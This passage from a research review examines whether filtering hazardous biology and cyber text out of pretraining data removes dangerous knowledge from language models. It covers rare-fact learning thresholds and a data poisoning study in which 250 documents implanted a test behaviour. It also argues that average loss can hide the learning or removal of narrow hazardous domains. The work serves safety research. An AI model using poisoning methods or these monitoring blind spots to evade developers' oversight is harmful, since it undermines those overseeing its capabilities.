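Repetition has a similar effect. Minder and colleagues explain that Dolma 3 repeats documents two to seven times depending on quality, but their classifier scored each document only once in each part of the corpus. If a scientific paper appears seven times and a typical web page twice, the paper's weight relative to the web page is 3.5 times as large in training as in a list of unique documents.

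These filters can also miss some hazardous text. O'Brien and colleagues used an English blocklist on their main corpus, which was also in English. A Russian translation of a paper on the list's subjects could therefore pass without a match. Text that presents the same knowledge in another form is also hard to recognise. The team's labelled examples were almost all scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite them as lectures, exams and articles to train the classifier on those forms too. A developer who used the same technique to enlarge a training set could multiply the hazardous text without adding new facts.

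A more basic problem is that harmless text can contribute to a dangerous capability. Rathi and Radford note that some training text improves a model's ability in a subject without containing knowledge of that subject. When Kyle O'Brien, the first author of the filtering study, discussed its limits on the forum LessWrong (O'Brien, 2026), one reader objected that a capable model could work out how to make a weapon from general physics and chemistry. If so, the text behind the capability would include much of science, and no filter could remove it without making the model less useful. This is a reason to treat the hazardous share as a measure of explicit knowledge only. How much a model can reconstruct depends on its reasoning, and better models should be able to reconstruct more.

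### Biology and cyber operations

Text about computer security is easier to find than text about biological weapons, and there is probably more of it. *RedSage* (2026), which describes a language model for security work, reports a search of 17.2 trillion tokens of web text collected between 2013 and 2024. A classifier identified about 89.8 billion of them, or 0.52%, as cybersecurity text. The paper also gives a figure of 0.77%, but its token counts imply 0.52%. The proportion rose over the period.

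This estimate has its own base-rate problem. The classifier's scores on test articles imply that it wrongly flagged about 1% of those on other subjects. It flagged only 0.51% of the web documents in total, so its false-positive rate must have been lower on the web than in the test, but the test doesn't show how much lower. A rate of 0.25% on the web would account for about half of the flagged documents.

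Much of the correctly flagged text would also be about defence. The same project assembled by hand a smaller collection of public security resources, totalling about 150 million tokens. Roughly 38 million, or a quarter, come from sources that the project classes as offensive skills, such as hacking tutorials and solutions to hacking competitions. The rest includes encyclopedia articles, manuals and catalogues of known weaknesses. An attacker could use many of those too, so offensive and defensive text are at least as hard to separate as hazardous and harmless virology.

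The larger difference from biology is that hacking depends heavily on ordinary programming. To find flaws in software, a model has to understand how software works. It can learn this from source code, which developers include in bulk because programming is one of the main commercial uses of their models. O'Brien thinks it is "plausibly difficult" to remove offensive cyber knowledge without damaging other software skills, but had expected the same of biology before trying it.

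Dilution in the average is therefore less of a problem for cyber operations. If code made up 10% of the mixture, as in the earlier illustration, a half-nat improvement on code would lower the average loss by 0.05 nats, more than 300 times the change in the biology example. Developers could detect that change, but they couldn't tell from it whether the model had become better at attacking software or only at writing it.

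## How models learn from rare text

Whether a model learns the contents of hazardous text depends on the model's size as well as how much of that text is in the training mixture. A small model can train on a fact thousands of times without learning it, while a larger one learns it from the same mixture.

### Where a model's capacity goes

A model can store only a limited amount of information, roughly two bits per parameter according to earlier experiments. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss, so this capacity tends to go wherever it lowers the average most. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu et al., 2025) compares this to packing a knapsack that is too small for everything, where the best items to pack are those worth the most for their size.

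Suppose a fact takes ten bits to store. A model that has stored it saves ten bits of loss every time the fact comes up, so each stored bit lowers the average loss by $f$ bits, where $f$ is how often the fact comes up per token of training text. The same bit of capacity could instead improve predictions of ordinary web text. If the loss on web text follows the usual power law, $E + A M^{-\alpha}$, where $M$ is the model's capacity, one more bit lowers it by $\alpha A M^{-(1+\alpha)}$. When web text makes up nearly all of the mixture, the fact is worth storing only if

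$$f > \frac{\alpha A}{M^{1+\alpha}}$$

A small model still has many common patterns to learn, and spending capacity on them lowers its loss more than spending it on rare facts. A larger model has already learned the most useful common patterns, so at some point a rare fact becomes the better use of the next bit of capacity. If all the facts in a dataset are equally frequent, they all reach that point together. A slight increase in model size, or in the dataset's share of the training mixture, can then take the model from learning almost none of the facts to learning most of them. The values at which this happens are called the critical model size and the critical mixing ratio.

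The derivation assumes that training makes the best possible use of the model's capacity, which real training may not do. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) describes a process that would lead to a similar result. Each rare example adjusts the parameters slightly. In a small model, updates from common text change the same parameters in other directions and undo the adjustment before the next rare example arrives. A large model has already learned the common text well enough that these updates are weak, so the adjustments from rare examples add up.

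They tested this on models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters by inserting artificial tasks into the training text, at rates from about 1,000 examples per batch down to one every ten batches. Only the larger models learned the rarer tasks. Models also did worse when the same number of examples came in clumps with long gaps between them, as one would expect if forgetting were part of the problem.

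### Biographies mixed with web text

To test their theory, Gu and colleagues generated biographies of fictional people. Each biography gave five randomly chosen facts (birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer) in sentences whose wording and order varied. They mixed the biographies with educational web pages and trained models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters. A model got credit for a fact if it completed a sentence about the person with exactly the right answer, which guessing would do 0.44% of the time.

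With the mixture fixed, models below a certain size scored close to zero on 320,000 biographies, and somewhat larger ones scored above 60%. The critical size was smaller when biographies made up more of the mixture. Changing the mixing ratio for a model with 70 million parameters, trained on 32 billion tokens, gave these averages over three runs:

| Biographies' share of the mixture | Accuracy |
|---|---|
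| 10% to 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

The jump was sharper for a model with 410 million parameters and 1.28 million biographies. Its accuracy was still near zero at a mixing ratio of 30%, but reached about 80% at 40%. Models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters also showed a jump, though in much shorter runs with fewer biographies.

The small models had enough capacity to memorize the biographies. Each biography contains about 46 bits of random information, so at two bits per parameter, all 320,000 would take up only about a tenth of the capacity of a 70-million-parameter model. The models failed to learn them because using that capacity for the rest of the mixture reduced training loss more.

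Longer training made little difference. At a mixing ratio of 20%, Gu and colleagues trained the 70-million-parameter model for 16 times as long, until it had seen each biography about 3,000 times, and the 410-million-parameter model for four times as long, until it had seen each one about 200 times. Both still scored near zero. For the smaller model, halving a high mixing ratio roughly doubled the training needed to reach a given accuracy, but below 40% the training needed grew much faster. At 25% it was more than twice what an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios predicted.

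Removing biographies from the training data did raise the score. At a mixing ratio of 20%, the 410-million-parameter model scored 0.42% with the full set of 1.28 million biographies and 1.22% with 800,000. With 720,000, repeated more often to fill the same 20%, it scored 39.81%.

These results are more relevant to hazardous text than the high mixing ratios make them seem. A ratio of 20% or 30% is hundreds of times the hazardous share in the worked example, but in the theory, learning depends on how often each fact appears. The model learned almost nothing from 800,000 biographies, when each accounted for one token in 4 million, but learned a great deal from 720,000, when each accounted for one in 3.6 million. The runs with the full set are consistent with the same threshold, since one in 4.3 million was too rare and one in 3.2 million was enough.

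### Skills have thresholds too

Gu and colleagues found the same kind of jump in a simple mathematical skill. They replaced every document containing "slope" in a dataset of mathematical web pages with worked examples of calculating the slope of a line between two points, then mixed the dataset with ordinary web text. Accuracy on new problems stayed low until the model size or the mixing ratio passed a critical value, and then rose quickly. At a mixing ratio of 40%, a model reached 60% accuracy after seeing less than 5% of the possible problems, so it must have learned a method that worked on problems it hadn't seen.

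A second task was to find the largest of 30 numbers. The examples made up less than 0.02% of the mathematical dataset, which was half of the mixture, so they were less than 0.01% of the training text. The share in the worked example is larger, at 0.03%. A 70-million-parameter model learned from fewer than 3,500 different examples to get 60% of new problems right. Finding a maximum is much easier than planning an experiment, but the result shows that a small share of the text doesn't rule out learning a general procedure.

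### How the threshold falls as models grow

The formula predicts that the critical frequency falls as a power of model size, with an exponent of $1+\alpha$. To check this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups that appeared at different frequencies and looked for the first group on which accuracy fell below 80%. The measured exponent was 1.152, compared with 1.283 predicted from the loss on web text. For a dataset of equally frequent facts, the critical mixing ratio falls with the same exponent. With the measured exponent, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are 14 times rarer.

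A similar relationship appeared in public models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often a fact occurs in training text. The slope varied between families, so a single exponent is unlikely to hold for every model.

Even so, the power law suggests that thresholds in frontier models are very low. If it holds from 410 million parameters up to 410 billion, a model of the larger size trained on 15 trillion tokens would need to see a biography only about 5 to 15 times. The experiment used much smaller models, and some real facts are easier to store than random biographical details. But the estimate suggests that a large model could learn much of what a few papers and reviews repeat.

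In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence at a more realistic scale. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into web text, repeating some items up to 256 times. The insertions made up 0.08% of a 100-billion-token corpus and 0.016% of a 500-billion-token one, and the worked example's 0.03% falls between the two. When the smaller corpus contained 16 copies of a biography, an 8-billion-parameter model could fill in a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy if given the rest of the biography. It did much worse when given only the person's name. The 8-billion-parameter models also needed fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter models.

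### Why 250 documents can be enough

A result about data poisoning (deliberately planting training text to change a model's behaviour) seems to contradict the idea of a critical mixing ratio. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, implanted a simple, harmless test behaviour in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. In every case 250 documents were enough, while 100 were not. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Training models of the two smallest sizes on half or twice the usual amount of text didn't change the outcome.

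One model learned a behaviour from 250 documents, while another failed to learn biographies it had seen 3,000 times. Much of this conflict disappears when we compare single items. In the largest poisoning run, the test behaviour accounted for about one token in 620,000. That is six times the share the 410-million-parameter model needed to learn a single biography, and the poisoned model was about 30 times larger, so it should have needed a much smaller share.

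The power law also helps explain why the number of documents stayed constant. Developers who follow the usual rule increase the training text in proportion to the number of parameters. Between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the text grows about 22-fold, so the same 250 documents become 22 times rarer. With the measured exponent, the critical frequency would fall about 35-fold over that range, so a fixed number of documents can stay above it.

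But this doesn't explain the runs in which the model stayed the same size and only the amount of training text changed. Wei and colleagues found that 8-billion-parameter models that had seen the same number of copies of inserted text memorised it less well when the corpus was larger. In their experiments, the inserted text's share of the corpus mattered as well as the number of copies.

The most likely explanation is that the models had to learn different things. Storing a random fact, such as one person's employer, reduces loss only when that fact comes up, while a simple pattern takes little capacity and helps with every example that follows it. If a rule takes 100 bits to store and saves 1,000 bits each time it applies, it saves ten times as much per bit stored as a random fact that comes up equally often, so its critical frequency is ten times lower. *Hallucination is a Consequence of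 Space-Optimality* (2026) formalizes the general point that structured knowledge and random facts compete for the same limited capacity, and that structure often gets priority.

On this account, a model learns rare material only if two conditions hold. The material must be frequent enough to be worth the capacity it takes up in a model of that size, and the model must see enough examples of it. The poisoning documents probably met the first condition easily in every run, so success depended on the number of examples. In the biography experiment, the material wasn't frequent enough for the small models to meet the first condition, so thousands of repetitions didn't help.

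### Which case hazardous knowledge resembles

The poisoning result shows that a model can learn from text that makes up a very small percentage of its training data, but it doesn't show that 250 papers would teach a model to make a biological weapon. Knowledge of how to make a weapon is closer to the biographies than to the test behaviour. It consists of many particulars, such as materials, conditions and reasons for failure, and learning one doesn't supply the others.

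Hazardous facts should also have lower thresholds than random ones. Gu and colleagues assume that the biographies and the web text have no information in common, but virology overlaps heavily with the rest of biology. A model that has already learned how proteins fold and how cells copy DNA has less left to store about a particular virus. The reduction probably varies a lot from fact to fact. A general principle may follow almost entirely from what the model has already learned, whereas an arbitrary quantity or the name of a strain may be nearly as hard to store as a stranger's birthday.

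How a fact is written also affects how well a model learns it. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues continued training a partly trained 410-million-parameter model on a mixture containing biographies from Wikipedia. When they added short summaries of the key facts, equal to 30% of the biographical text, while keeping the total share of biographical text at 10%, the model learned about 20 times as many facts. A model might similarly learn more from a table in a review article than from many pages of discussion, even though the table adds very little to the share of hazardous text.

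The timing of rare text also affects how much a model memorises. When Wei and colleagues inserted their text only in the first quarter of training, the final model hadn't memorised it. When they inserted it only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when they spread it over the whole run. The scientific papers that developers add during annealing therefore matter more than their share of the training data suggests.

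None of this gives a reliable threshold for any particular hazard. That would require knowing how often each fact appears in the training data, how much of it the model can infer from other text, and how large the model is. Developers know the model's size and could, with some effort, estimate how often each fact appears in their own data. Estimating how much the model can infer is much harder.

### Abrupt learning under a smooth average

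The capacity theory implies that a model can start learning a rare domain it previously knew nothing about without any sign of it in the average loss. At the critical size, by definition, another bit of capacity lowers the average loss by the same amount whether it goes to the rare facts or to web text. So when capacity starts going to the rare facts, the loss curve has no jump or sudden change in slope.

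The loss on the rare text does change abruptly. Gu and colleagues found that the jump appeared in held-out loss on the biographies as well as in accuracy, so it wasn't just a result of counting only exact answers as correct. The loss on web text was nearly the same before and after the jump. The model trained on 720,000 biographies learned about 40% of the facts and had a web loss of 2.687, while the one trained on 800,000 learned about 1% and had a web loss of 2.688. An average over the whole mixture would have shown the difference in this experiment, because biographies made up a fifth of the text. If they had made up 0.03%, the difference would have been too small to distinguish from noise.

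Wang and colleagues saw a model learn individual tokens abruptly within one training run, and they found the same pattern when they compared 60 models ranging from about 400 million to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a typical token dropped over a fairly narrow range of model sizes, and that range differed from token to token. Different runs of the same model also learned a given token at about the same point in training, so the timing seems to depend mostly on the text rather than chance.

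Suppose a developer trains a model, later trains one ten times larger on the same data mixture, and forecasts the larger model's average loss almost exactly. The larger model may learn facts that were up to 14 times too rare for the smaller one to learn. If a hazardous subject consists mostly of such facts, the smaller model would have done little better than chance on it, and the larger one could learn most of it.

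Real subjects are less uniform than the biographies, so models learn them more gradually. Some facts about a pathogen are in every textbook and others are in a single paper, so the model size needed to learn them varies. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Reference quality rose steadily with model size and with the number of publications on a topic. In the Llama family, the share of references that passed every check was 30% for the model with 8 billion parameters, 63% at 70 billion and 72% at 405 billion. The larger models also recalled less-cited papers. The median correctly recalled paper had 2,419 citations for the 8-billion model and 806 for the 405-billion model.

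Even DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored only 0.43 out of 1 on references about preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with just 32 publications, compared with 0.90 on climate change. References are an unusually demanding test because a model must get names, dates and titles right, so these scores may understate what it knows about the subjects. They are still a reason to be cautious about the extrapolation to frontier models.

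How abruptly a model learns a hazardous subject therefore depends on how evenly the literature covers the subject's facts. A model should learn a broad subject such as virology gradually, because some of its facts appear much more often than others. It could learn a narrow technique much more suddenly if a handful of papers describe the technique in similar detail, since those facts appear about equally often.

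A model that learns facts gradually can also improve fairly suddenly at tasks that depend on them. If a task requires ten independent facts, a model that has learned half of all such facts has about a 0.1% chance of having learned all ten, while a model that has learned 95% of them has about a 60% chance.

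## What happens when hazardous text is removed

To measure how much a model's learning of a rare subject depends on text about that subject, researchers train two models in the same way, except that they remove some of that text from one model's training data, and compare the results. The subject they want to keep out is the forget domain, and the subjects they want to preserve are the retain domain. If the models differ on the forget domain but match on the retain domain, their average losses will be nearly the same, so the average loss can't show whether a model has learned the rare subject.

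Researchers replace the text they remove so that the filtered and unfiltered models train on the same amount. O'Brien and colleagues repeated a little of the remaining text, while Chen and colleagues drew the filtered dataset from a larger pool. Either way, the filtered model gets slightly more training on everything else, so it can finish with a lower loss on the retain domain than the unfiltered model.

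| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Forget domain | What the study measured on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Proxy knowledge for biological weapons | Test scores only |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" (no number given) | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Test scores only |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Medicine | Loss and test scores |
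| *Beyond Data Filtering* | 254 million | Biology | Loss only |
| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion | Viral proteins | Loss and test scores |

None of these studies measured a language model's loss on weapons-related text. They measured loss only in stand-in cases and used test questions to assess weapons knowledge.

### Tests of weapons-related knowledge

O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered model and several filtered ones on 550 billion tokens each. For one filtered model, they applied the keyword blocklist throughout training. For another, they also applied the classifier during annealing. The filtered models scored no better than chance on the version of the WMDP biology test that hides the answer options. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the 868 multiple-choice questions that are hard to guess, but the team did not report chance-level scores there.

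The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, which covered 53 of the 57 subjects in MMLU (a broad exam-style benchmark), everyday physical reasoning, common sense, and predicting the last word of a passage. This was true even though the blocklist removed over 8% of the documents, most of them probably harmless. At this model size, then, general test scores are almost useless for telling whether the training text included the hazardous papers.

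Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect. Their filter reduced accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would score 25%. They call this a 33% reduction because it removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance. The drop is about five times its standard error, if the 0.4-point margins they give for each score are standard errors. It is probably real, but neither model had much of the knowledge being tested. Both scored well below the 46% that always picking the longest answer would get on the biology questions.

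They also compared the models' perplexity on prose and code. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a rise of 0.01 nats raises it by about 1%. They found no significant change at the filtering threshold they chose, and no significant drop on general knowledge or on harmless chemistry and biology questions. The mathematics results were noisier, with filtering helping at some thresholds and hurting at others. Ordinary prose and code contain little about weapons, so the perplexity results are evidence that filtering didn't harm the models on the retain domain, but they don't measure how much the loss on hazardous text rose.

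### Measuring the damage in compute

Rathi and Radford used medicine as the forget domain because they couldn't train models large enough to have dangerous capabilities. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the smaller ones did too poorly on medical exam questions for their scores to show whether filtering had worked. Loss was informative at every size, and the researchers measured it on medical papers, on biology papers as a closely related retain domain, and on papers about other subjects.

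The study compared two ways of filtering out medical text. Document filtering drops a whole document if a classifier labels it medical. Token filtering keeps the document but stops the model from learning to predict the medical tokens in it. One version, masking, still lets the model read those tokens as context for the others, while the other, removal, also hides them behind a placeholder. Token filtering is more precise because about half the tokens in the dropped documents weren't medical, and many of the kept documents had a few medical tokens.

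To express the damage to the forget domain, they used a compute slowdown. Suppose a filtered model trained with compute $C_f$ reaches a medical loss of $L_f$. Researchers use the loss curve of the unfiltered models to find the compute $C_b$ at which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss. The slowdown is

$$S = \frac{C_f}{C_b}, \qquad \text{where } L_b(C_b) = L_f(C_f)$$

At 1.8 billion parameters, document filtering caused about a 30-fold slowdown, and token removal caused a more than 7,000-fold slowdown. Assuming 20 training tokens per parameter, the document-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the model trained with token removal did about as well as an unfiltered one with 22 million.

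Because loss falls slowly with compute, a moderate change in loss can mean a large slowdown. If the medical loss were proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is compute and the exponent is illustrative, a 30-fold slowdown would mean a 19% higher loss, and a 7,000-fold slowdown a 56% higher loss. The 7,000-fold figure is less certain because it seems to depend on extending the unfiltered curve well below the smallest model in the series, which used about 1/890 of the compute of the largest.

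Still, the tests consistently show that token filtering removed most of what the model would have known about medicine. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on science outside biology and medicine or on other subjects. Their answers to ordinary health questions were also much worse. Asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes. The document-filtered model gave a confused but more relevant answer about food poisoning.

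Rathi and Radford also found that filtering was about a tenth as effective when it started 40% of the way through training as when it started at the beginning. A developer who filters only the high-quality text added near the end of training would therefore leave much of the hazardous knowledge in the model.

Medical text is far more common in the experiment's training text than weapons text is in anyone's. The document filter flagged 18% of documents, and about half the tokens in them were medical, so medical text made up at least 9% of the corpus. If loss on that text rose by half a nat, the average would rise by about 0.045 nats, which a developer could easily detect. The experiment shows that filtering can separate one subject from related ones, but it doesn't test whether the effect would be hard to see in the average loss.

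### Biology on Wikipedia

*Beyond Data Filtering* used a smaller forget domain. The researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on 3.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia, 3.7% of which came from biology articles. They measured loss on held-out articles about biology, about related subjects such as medicine and chemistry, and about general subjects such as history and culture.

Besides filtering, the researchers tested a method called knowledge localisation, which sets aside a small part of the network for biology and lets text labelled as biology change only that part. After training, they set that part's parameters to zero. They hoped that biology from mislabelled articles would also end up mostly in the reserved part and be deleted with it.

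The results are reported as a compute penalty, which is the percentage of training compute that an unfiltered model could do without and still match the filtered model. A penalty of 95% is a 20-fold slowdown, and 99% is a 100-fold slowdown. A negative penalty means the filtered model did better than the unfiltered one.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove biology articles | 95% | 7% | −10% |
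| Remove related subjects as well | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Localise biology, then delete it | 99% | 38% | 5% |

Removing the biology articles made the model much worse at biology and slightly better at general subjects, because it spent the same compute on less varied text. These changes move average loss in opposite directions. When loss follows a power law in compute, a small percentage change in loss is roughly proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which compute changes. A 20-fold slowdown on 3.7% of the text therefore contributes 0.037 × ln 20, or about 0.11, while a 10% gain on the other 96.3% contributes 0.963 × ln 1.1, or about 0.09. If all subjects had similar losses and scaled at similar rates, the two would largely cancel.

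That estimate leaves out the damage to related subjects, which would raise the average loss slightly. But it shows that matching the amount of training can hide the removal of a whole subject, even one that makes up several percent of the text. A developer who filtered out biology and looked only at the average loss could conclude that the filtering had almost no effect.

A high domain loss can also be misleading. Deleting part of a network may make the model give extremely low probabilities to a few specialised words, which raises the loss on a subject without erasing much knowledge of it. The researchers corrected for this by adjusting the overall probability of each token before measuring loss. They also checked individual tokens and found that the increase in loss was spread widely across the biology text, which makes it more likely that the models had lost real knowledge. However, the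 models were too small for a meaningful test of dangerous capabilities.

### What a mixed average would have shown

Maiwald and colleagues' study of protein models comes closest to testing the arithmetic, because its forget domain is under 1% of the corpus and it measures loss on both domains. The models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, much as language models learn from words. To measure loss, the researchers hid one amino acid at a time and recorded the probability the model gave the correct one. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, each on about 315 billion tokens, and tested them on 5,161 viral proteins and 3,000 others.

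The full corpus had 49.5 million sequences, of which 434,907, or 0.878%, were viral. If only the loss on viral proteins rises, the average loss over the whole corpus rises by 0.00878 times as much. This calculation gives each sequence equal weight, as the researchers do when they measure loss.

| Parameters | Rise in viral loss after removing viral sequences (nats) | Resulting rise in the mixed average (nats) |
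|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.00005 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0002 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.0006 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.0011 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.0015 |

The loss on non-viral proteins also differed between the filtered and unfiltered models, by up to 0.008 nats in either direction. The researchers trained each model only once, so a difference that small could be due to chance. Yet 0.008 nats is five times the largest effect of viral learning on the mixed average.

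In one comparison, the average loss would not have shown that filtering made the model worse on viral proteins. The team measured the loss of the 650-million-parameter models on a separate validation set throughout training. By the end, the filtered model, which had trained on no viral sequences, had a viral loss 0.107 nats higher than the unfiltered model's, which would add 0.0009 nats to the mixed average. But its loss on non-viral proteins was 0.001 to 0.003 nats lower throughout training, so its average would have been equal to the unfiltered model's or up to 0.002 nats lower.

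The gap of 0.36 to 0.44 nats mentioned earlier is also for models of this size, but seems to apply only to proteins from viruses that infect humans. For most of that group, the paper's breakdown gives 0.361 nats. Across all the viral test proteins, the gap was 0.125 nats, and it rose to 0.161 when the researchers also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones. Even if a gap of 0.44 nats applied to every viral protein in the corpus, the mixed average would rise by less than 0.004 nats.

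The true effect on the average is probably smaller than the table suggests. Proteins from human-infecting viruses showed most of the damage, and they made up 43% of the viral test set but only 13% of the viral sequences in the corpus. Reweighting the groups to match the corpus gives a viral gap of at most 0.07 nats at 650 million parameters and a change in the average of about 0.0006 nats.

### One viral family

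In the 3-billion-parameter model, Maiwald and colleagues attribute about 77.5% of the total rise in viral loss to a single family, the retroviruses, which include HIV. This counts only families with at least 20 test sequences. But retroviruses account for just 12,703 of the sequences that the filter removed, which is 3% of the viral sequences and 0.026% of the whole corpus, close to the 0.03% in the worked example.

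These figures imply that filtering raised the loss on retroviral proteins by roughly 0.7 nats. Multiplying that increase by the proteins' share of the corpus gives a rise of about 0.00018 nats in the average loss across the corpus, compared with 0.00015 in the worked example. The protein models are therefore a real case in which a large change in a narrow domain shifts the average by about as much as the arithmetic predicts.

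The unfiltered models also predicted retroviruses better than any other viral family, so their performance had further to fall when the researchers removed the sequences. At 3 billion parameters, the unfiltered model's loss was 1.05 nats on retroviruses and 1.64 on the next-best family. Across families, lower loss in the unfiltered models correlated with more damage from filtering.

A loss averaged over all viruses would therefore mostly reflect retroviruses. At 650 million parameters, filtering raised the loss by 0.070 nats on a group of officially controlled pathogens, but by only 0.008 on influenza A. The small influenza increase may be partly due to the experiment's design, since the researchers had removed close matches to a set of influenza proteins from every training set, including the unfiltered one. Still, the results show that the averaging problem can recur within a domain. A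 developer who tracked a single loss for all of virology could miss a change in the virus family that most worried them.

The effect of filtering was similarly concentrated in a practical task, predicting how mutations affect a protein. The researchers ranked mutations by the model's probabilities and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. In the 3-billion-parameter model, filtering lowered the average rank correlation on viral proteins by 0.124. The average fell by 0.342 on six sets of retroviral measurements, but by only 0.018 on nine sets from the influenza family.

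Removing more text gave quickly diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, removing only human-infecting viruses, 0.11% of the corpus, raised the viral loss by 0.102 nats. Removing all viruses and their close relatives excluded 42 times as many sequences but raised the loss only 1.6 times as much. Filters that removed some viral families also had little effect on the families that remained. The models' ability to predict a family's proteins depended mostly on sequences from that family.

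### Larger models lose more

Filtering did more damage to larger models in both the medical and the protein experiments. It raised viral loss nearly 30 times as much in the protein model with 3 billion parameters as in the one with 8 million. Filtered models still improved on the forget domain as they grew, but unfiltered ones improved faster. This fits the previous section's account of rare text, since removing text changes little in a model too small to have learned from it.

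Maiwald and colleagues compared how much filtered and unfiltered models improved on the mutation task when scaled from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. On viral proteins, they estimate that the filtered models gained 36% as much as the unfiltered ones, with a wide uncertainty range of 13% to 60%. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models gained 99% as much. Some skill with viruses therefore comes from other proteins, but most of the gain from scale depended on viral sequences.

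Small pilot experiments are therefore an unreliable guide to larger models. A developer who trained matched models with 8 million parameters would find that viral sequences hardly mattered, but that finding would not hold for the 3-billion-parameter model. The gap also widens with longer training. At 650 million parameters, the viral gap for the strictest filter grew from 0.058 nats after 25,000 steps to 0.147 after 150,000, and it was still growing when the run ended.

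The trend may not continue to frontier models, because larger models need fewer examples. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that sufficiently large models could learn a dangerous subject from the few passages that filters miss. They found that even small increases in labelling errors made filtering much less effective.

The power law from the biography experiments gives a rough estimate of the model size at which this might happen. If the blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used caught 98% of the relevant training text, as it did in their labelled test, each hazardous fact would appear about 50 times less often. A model about 30 times larger could learn facts that are 50 times rarer, so a model with around 200 billion parameters might learn from the text the filter missed what the 6.9-billion-parameter model learned from the full text. This is a long extrapolation, but it suggests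 that a filter's success at one model size is weak evidence that it will work on much larger models.

Knowledge localisation could help with text that a classifier misses. In a test with English and Spanish stories, *Beyond Data Filtering* treated Spanish as the knowledge to remove and left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After deletion, the model was only as good at Spanish as one trained normally on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But these models were tiny, and separating two languages is much easier than separating hazardous from harmless virology.

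### Knowledge, test-taking and supplied information

Multiple-choice scores can rise without any gain in knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tried to make their filtered models more ignorant by training them on hazardous papers that a language model had rewritten with false information, but the scores often went up. Text full of errors shouldn't teach correct facts, so they suspect that it made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the questions. The chance-level result on the version of the test with hidden options is therefore the strongest evidence that filtering had removed facts.

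Later training can also restore removed knowledge with modest effort. A low score or a high domain loss in testing may therefore not reflect what the model could do if others trained it further after its release.

The filtered models could also use hazardous information given to them in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write a question about each of 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and easy with it. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. The text left after filtering was enough for them to learn how to read a scientific abstract and apply it to a question.

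## Whether dangerous skills depend on general ability

Much of what an attacker would want from a model is ordinary skill, such as reading a scientific abstract. Making a weapon involves planning, buying equipment, combining facts from many papers and working out why an experiment failed. A model that is generally better at these tasks should also be better at them when the project is a weapon. Average loss closely tracks general ability, so a lower average loss could be a warning sign.

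A simple model shows how strong this argument is, and where it could fail. Suppose a project has $n$ ordinary steps, and the model gives good enough help on each with probability $s$. The project also needs some rare knowledge, which the model has with probability $k$. If these are all independent, the chance of good enough help throughout is

$$P = k\,s^{n}$$

With 30 steps and $k = 1$, raising $s$ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises $P$ from 4% to 74%. A modest general improvement can therefore turn a nearly useless assistant into a useful one. But if $k$ is 0.05, $P$ can't exceed 5%, however good the model is at the ordinary steps. Average loss tracks $s$ fairly well but $k$ poorly, so its value as a warning depends on whether $s$ or $k$ is the bottleneck for a given kind of misuse.

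### The general-capability score

The best-known evidence that hazardous knowledge rises with general ability comes from a study with a different purpose. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, wanted to know whether AI safety benchmarks measure anything other than general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks, which covered common sense, logic, mathematics, medicine and general knowledge. They rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmarks on which the models differed most. If $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on benchmark $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that benchmark, the model's capabilities score is

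$$G_i = \sum_{j} B_{ij}\,w_j$$

This one number captured 70.8% of the variance in the chat models' scores. In a separate analysis of 27 base models, which are pretrained but have no chat training, it captured 78.3%. Its values for the chat models ranged from −7.56, for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, to 4.85, for Mixtral 8x22B.

Ren and colleagues then ranked the chat models by capabilities score, by training compute where they could estimate it, and by their results on the WMDP benchmark. They scored WMDP so that ignorance counted as safety, which made their correlations negative. With the signs reversed, so that a higher WMDP score means more proxy knowledge, the rank correlations are:

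| WMDP subject | With capabilities score | With training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.875 | 0.911 |
| Chemistry | 0.811 | 0.830 |
| Cyber operations | 0.860 | 0.857 |

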